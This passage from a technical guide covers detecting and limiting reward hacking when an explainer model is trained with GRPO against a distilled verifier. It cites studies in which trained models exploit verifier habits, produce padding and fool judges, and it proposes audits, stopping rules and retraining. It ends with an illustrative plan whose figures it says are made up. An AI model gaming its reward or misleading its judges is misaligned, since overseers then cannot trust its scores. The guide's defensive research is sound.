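All these judges graded maths answers, so using exposure to audit an explanation verifier is an extrapolation. The reasoning should carry over, because GRPO reinforces accepted explanations in the same way. One difference is that an explainer probably writes restatements and invented details often enough without planting. Their exposures could be well above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which a pattern caught on in the main runs.

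Patterns in explanations are harder to count because recognising an invented bench takes a person or a large model, whereas a program can recognise a lone bracket. Acceptance also depends on wording, and the rate for one planted answer could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. The developer should therefore measure acceptance on bad explanations the explainer actually wrote.

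The sample also has to be large enough. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 explanations, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure is at most 0.19. If it doesn't appear in 200, its exposure could still be as high as 3.8.

It also helps to compare each pattern's acceptance rate with the verifier's acceptance rate for all explanations. Under GRPO, a pattern that the verifier accepts less often than average tends to become rarer, however common it is. This comparison would have helped with the one wrong prediction in the four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

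### Checks during training

The audit describes the explainer before training, and both rates change once training begins. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The developer therefore needs to keep measuring:

| Check | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original judge scores explanations of 300 held-out pairs | Every 25 steps | Errors that the verifier learned from the judge |
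| An unrelated judge scores the same explanations | Every 25 steps | Errors that both judges make |
| People grade a blind sample | Before training, halfway and before release | Small changes |
| A program counts words, cited facts, label words and repeated openings | Every step | Bad reasoning in ordinary wording |

The first check needs only about 3,600 judge calls over 300 training steps, while the verifier scores 76,800 explanations. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises and the judge's approval rate doesn't, the explainer is exploiting errors that the verifier makes and the judge doesn't.

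The unrelated judge should come from another developer and preferably do a different task, such as the claim-by-claim check suggested earlier. But even a strong judge can be misled. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which training against reasoning judges produced text that also misled the stronger judge used to measure quality.

People therefore need to grade some explanations too. If they graded 100 explanations the verifier accepted before training and 100 it accepted during training, they would usually detect a rise in the share of bad ones from 20% to 40%, but not from 20% to 25%.

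Counting features of the model's outputs takes almost no effort and can reveal a habit early. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". An explanation can become padded without getting longer, so the developer should count cited facts as well as words.

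Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They show the trained model the grading checklist and have it write ten answers to each question. They then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the checklist. A smaller gap suggests the model has learned to meet the checklist's criteria without seeing it. In four runs, this measure correlated closely (0.91 to 0.97) with the scores of a panel of strong judges, and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's best score. The training verifier's score, by contrast, peaked at or near the end of every run. Nobody has tried this check with an explainer, where the judge's instructions could serve as the checklist.

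### A stopping rule

The developer should set the stopping rule before training, because a rising verifier score makes it tempting to continue. A reasonable rule is to stop when the original judge's approval is at least eight percentage points below its best value at two consecutive checks, and then return to the best checkpoint. Eight points is roughly the margin of error for the difference between two separate samples of 300 with approval near 50%. Using the same pairs at every check should make the comparison more precise.

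This rule may stop a run slightly early, but in the worked curve based on Gao and colleagues, stopping early did less harm than stopping late. If one of the counts jumps, someone should read a sample, since the jump may be harmless. The judge's scores determine which checkpoint to keep, so the final test should use pairs that weren't used for that choice.

### Relabelling and retraining

The most direct correction is to have the judge label fresh explanations and retrain the verifier on them. Each round takes a few thousand judge calls, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

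Baldo and colleagues tested a version of it on the counselling task. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies in which one reply showed an exploited habit and the other didn't, added them to the 30,000 pairs the reward model had learned from, and retrained it. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A model trained against the new version exploited it too, mostly through different habits. However, the old reward model already scored the preferred replies highly, so the new data could have repeated that model's other mistakes. New verdicts from a large judge might work better.

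More frequent updates had some success in maths. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the reward model learns from new examples at every training step. A strict program finds a correct solution among the latest attempts by the model being trained, and a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct solution above the rewritten one. Average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose by 0.54%. The method depends on the program, and in a preliminary test about 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Explanations have no equivalent program, so the large judge would have to approve the good examples.

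Retraining a verifier can protect it against a known weakness. Gupta and Joshi report a study that fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Average false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses they had caused no longer happened. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining is therefore worth doing when the audit or the checks find a specific error, as long as the developer repeats the audit afterwards.

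Baldo and colleagues correct the reward during training without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent replies and may write a new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Late in training, the average score on a counselling benchmark was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. On a creative writing benchmark, it was 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, but another judge found a similar gap. With a distilled verifier, a second model would have to check every explanation, which offsets some of the savings from distillation.

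### Adding more judges

Scoring with an ensemble of judges takes several times as much compute as scoring with one, and the evidence that it helps is weak. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes. In the maths experiments described earlier, a unanimous panel accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. A single claim-by-claim check is probably a better use of the compute.

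### Sending uncertain cases to the large judge

A developer can also keep the small verifier for easy cases and send the rest to the judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two responses. The model also estimates how far each comparison lies from its training data, and comparisons above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1. A close call between two responses similar to the training data stays with the small model, because a stronger judge may be no better at deciding it.

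On RewardBench, the small model alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending a selected 9.2% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 89.2%, while sending the same number chosen at random gave 87.5%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%. Checking the whole benchmark took 107 seconds with the small model alone, 245 seconds when 9.2% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, and 1,113 seconds with DeepSeek-R1 alone.

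The benefit in training was less clear. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 28.1% to 29.8%, but sending 6.4% at random lowered it to 26.5%. There is no obvious reason why a better judge should do harm, so differences of one or two points may be chance.

Routing can only catch errors where the small verifier is uncertain. If the verifier gives a bench explanation a confident 0.95, routing never sends that explanation to the judge.

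### Validating the verifier's confidence

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied these confident mistakes. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful, and the reward is one minus that probability. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts are right. With 100 labelled examples, this was 0.93.
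2. Test the judge on other labelled examples to see which way its confident errors go. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. During training, have two other judges measure how much harm Jev confidently passes.
4. Have people check a sample of the final outputs.

The third stage separates the amount of harm that gets through from its share of the remaining harm. In the main run, the harm that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, but its share of the remaining harm rose because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't. An explainer could show the same pattern, with bench explanations making up more of the bad explanations while becoming rarer. The developer should worry if the total number of bench explanations rises.

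When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a pass-or-fail reward with a cut-off of 0.5, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Developers should therefore be cautious about rounding a verifier's score to accept or reject, although a stricter cut-off might have worked better.

In the audited sample, people found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, the second judge used when Jev is uncertain, caught none of them, and two frontier models each caught one. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut the share of harmful responses it confidently passed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

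The human labels were not fully reliable either, because the two annotators often disagreed (kappa of 0.21) and none of the 10 responses was labeled harmful by both. Even so, people confirmed only 13.3% of the confident misses that another model had flagged, so the model-based estimates were seven to nine times too high. Judges are more useful for tracking a trend than for measuring how many bad outputs remain.

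The offline tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever the judge changes, since scoring 4,324 examples with a new version of Jev cost $0.14. The same procedure would suit an explanation verifier, with "harmful" replaced by "contains an unsupported claim", but the results come from safety training and may differ for explanations.

### Replacing the score with a teacher

The last option removes the verifier from training. In Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees a checklist for each question. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. At each token, the teacher calculates which words it would have considered likely there, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

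loss = average over tokens of JS(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

JS is a clipped version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the stick pair, the teacher's checklist could include "claims nothing that the premise doesn't support". When the student begins to write about a bench, the teacher should give "bench" a low probability. The student then gets feedback at the word where it went wrong, which a single score for the whole explanation can't provide.

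Across four small models, this method raised scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on science questions. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by practically the same amounts, 5.9 and 4.5, but needed about 1.0 million and 1.6 million judge calls. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better on science (39.2% against 35.9% for one model) and about equally well on medicine.

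The teacher method also seemed to add fewer false claims than GRPO. In a medical test of one model, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 35.1% with the teacher method and to 45.1% with GRPO. A language model checked the claims, and most results come from single runs.

The student can learn only what the teacher does differently after reading the checklist. Rezaei and colleagues suggest measuring this difference first by comparing the model's answers with and without the checklist. In their tests, the checklist raised scores by 31 to 46 points, and the student kept roughly a tenth to a fifth of that gain. But their checklists were written for each question and often listed what the answer should contain, so a general rule against invented details would probably help an explainer less. The comparison takes only a few hundred explanations, so it is still worth trying before a long GRPO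 run.

### A plan for the stick pairs

Suppose a developer has the verifier from the earlier examples, which accepts 95% of good explanations, 10% of bad ones and 18.5% overall. The developer samples 4,000 explanations and has the large judge sort the bad ones by type, with people checking some of its work. Training will use 256 samples per step. (All the results below are made up.)

| Pattern | Propensity | Verifier accepts | Exposure |
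|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 10% | 3% | 0.8 |
| Invented detail, as in the bench explanation | 4% | 40% | 4.1 |
| Padding with irrelevant facts | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

Restatements are the most common flaw, but the verifier accepts them less often than the average explanation, so training should discourage them. Invented details are likely to spread first. Padding could become dominant later because the verifier accepts nearly all of it. The developer decides to fix the verifier's handling of both invented details and padding before training.

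The judge's instructions covered only whether the premise supports each claim, so the developer adds a question about whether each cited fact matters to the label. The judge then labels 2,000 new explanations, including sound ones with an invented or irrelevant detail added. After retraining, the verifier accepts 5% of explanations with invented details and 10% of those with irrelevant details, which lowers the exposures to 0.5 and 0.3. The developer also sets aside pairs for which the judge approved none of 16 trial explanations, because any explanation the verifier accepted for those pairs would probably be wrong.

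Training starts with the verifier's probability as the reward, a check every 25 steps and the stopping rule above.

| Step | Verifier accepts | Original judge approves | Unrelated judge approves | Facts cited per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 12% | 11% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 34% | 28% | 26% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 52% | 43% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 75 | 66% | 52% | 48% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 44% | 2.4 |
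| 125 | 83% | 43% | 37% | 3.1 |
| 150 | 89% | 41% | 33% | 3.6 |

The original judge's approval peaks at 52%. It is nine points below that peak at step 125 and eleven points below it at step 150, so the run stops there and the developer returns to the explainer from step 75. The number of cited facts nearly doubles between steps 75 and 150, which suggests that the explainer began using a kind of padding the new labels didn't cover.

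People then compare explanations from steps 0 and 75 without knowing which are which. If they don't prefer the later ones, the developer abandons the run and tries filtering or the teacher method. If people do prefer them, the developer can have the judge label explanations from steps 100 to 150, retrain the verifier, repeat the audit and resume training once from step 75. If people don't prefer the result of that second run, the developer keeps the explainer from step 75 and stops training.
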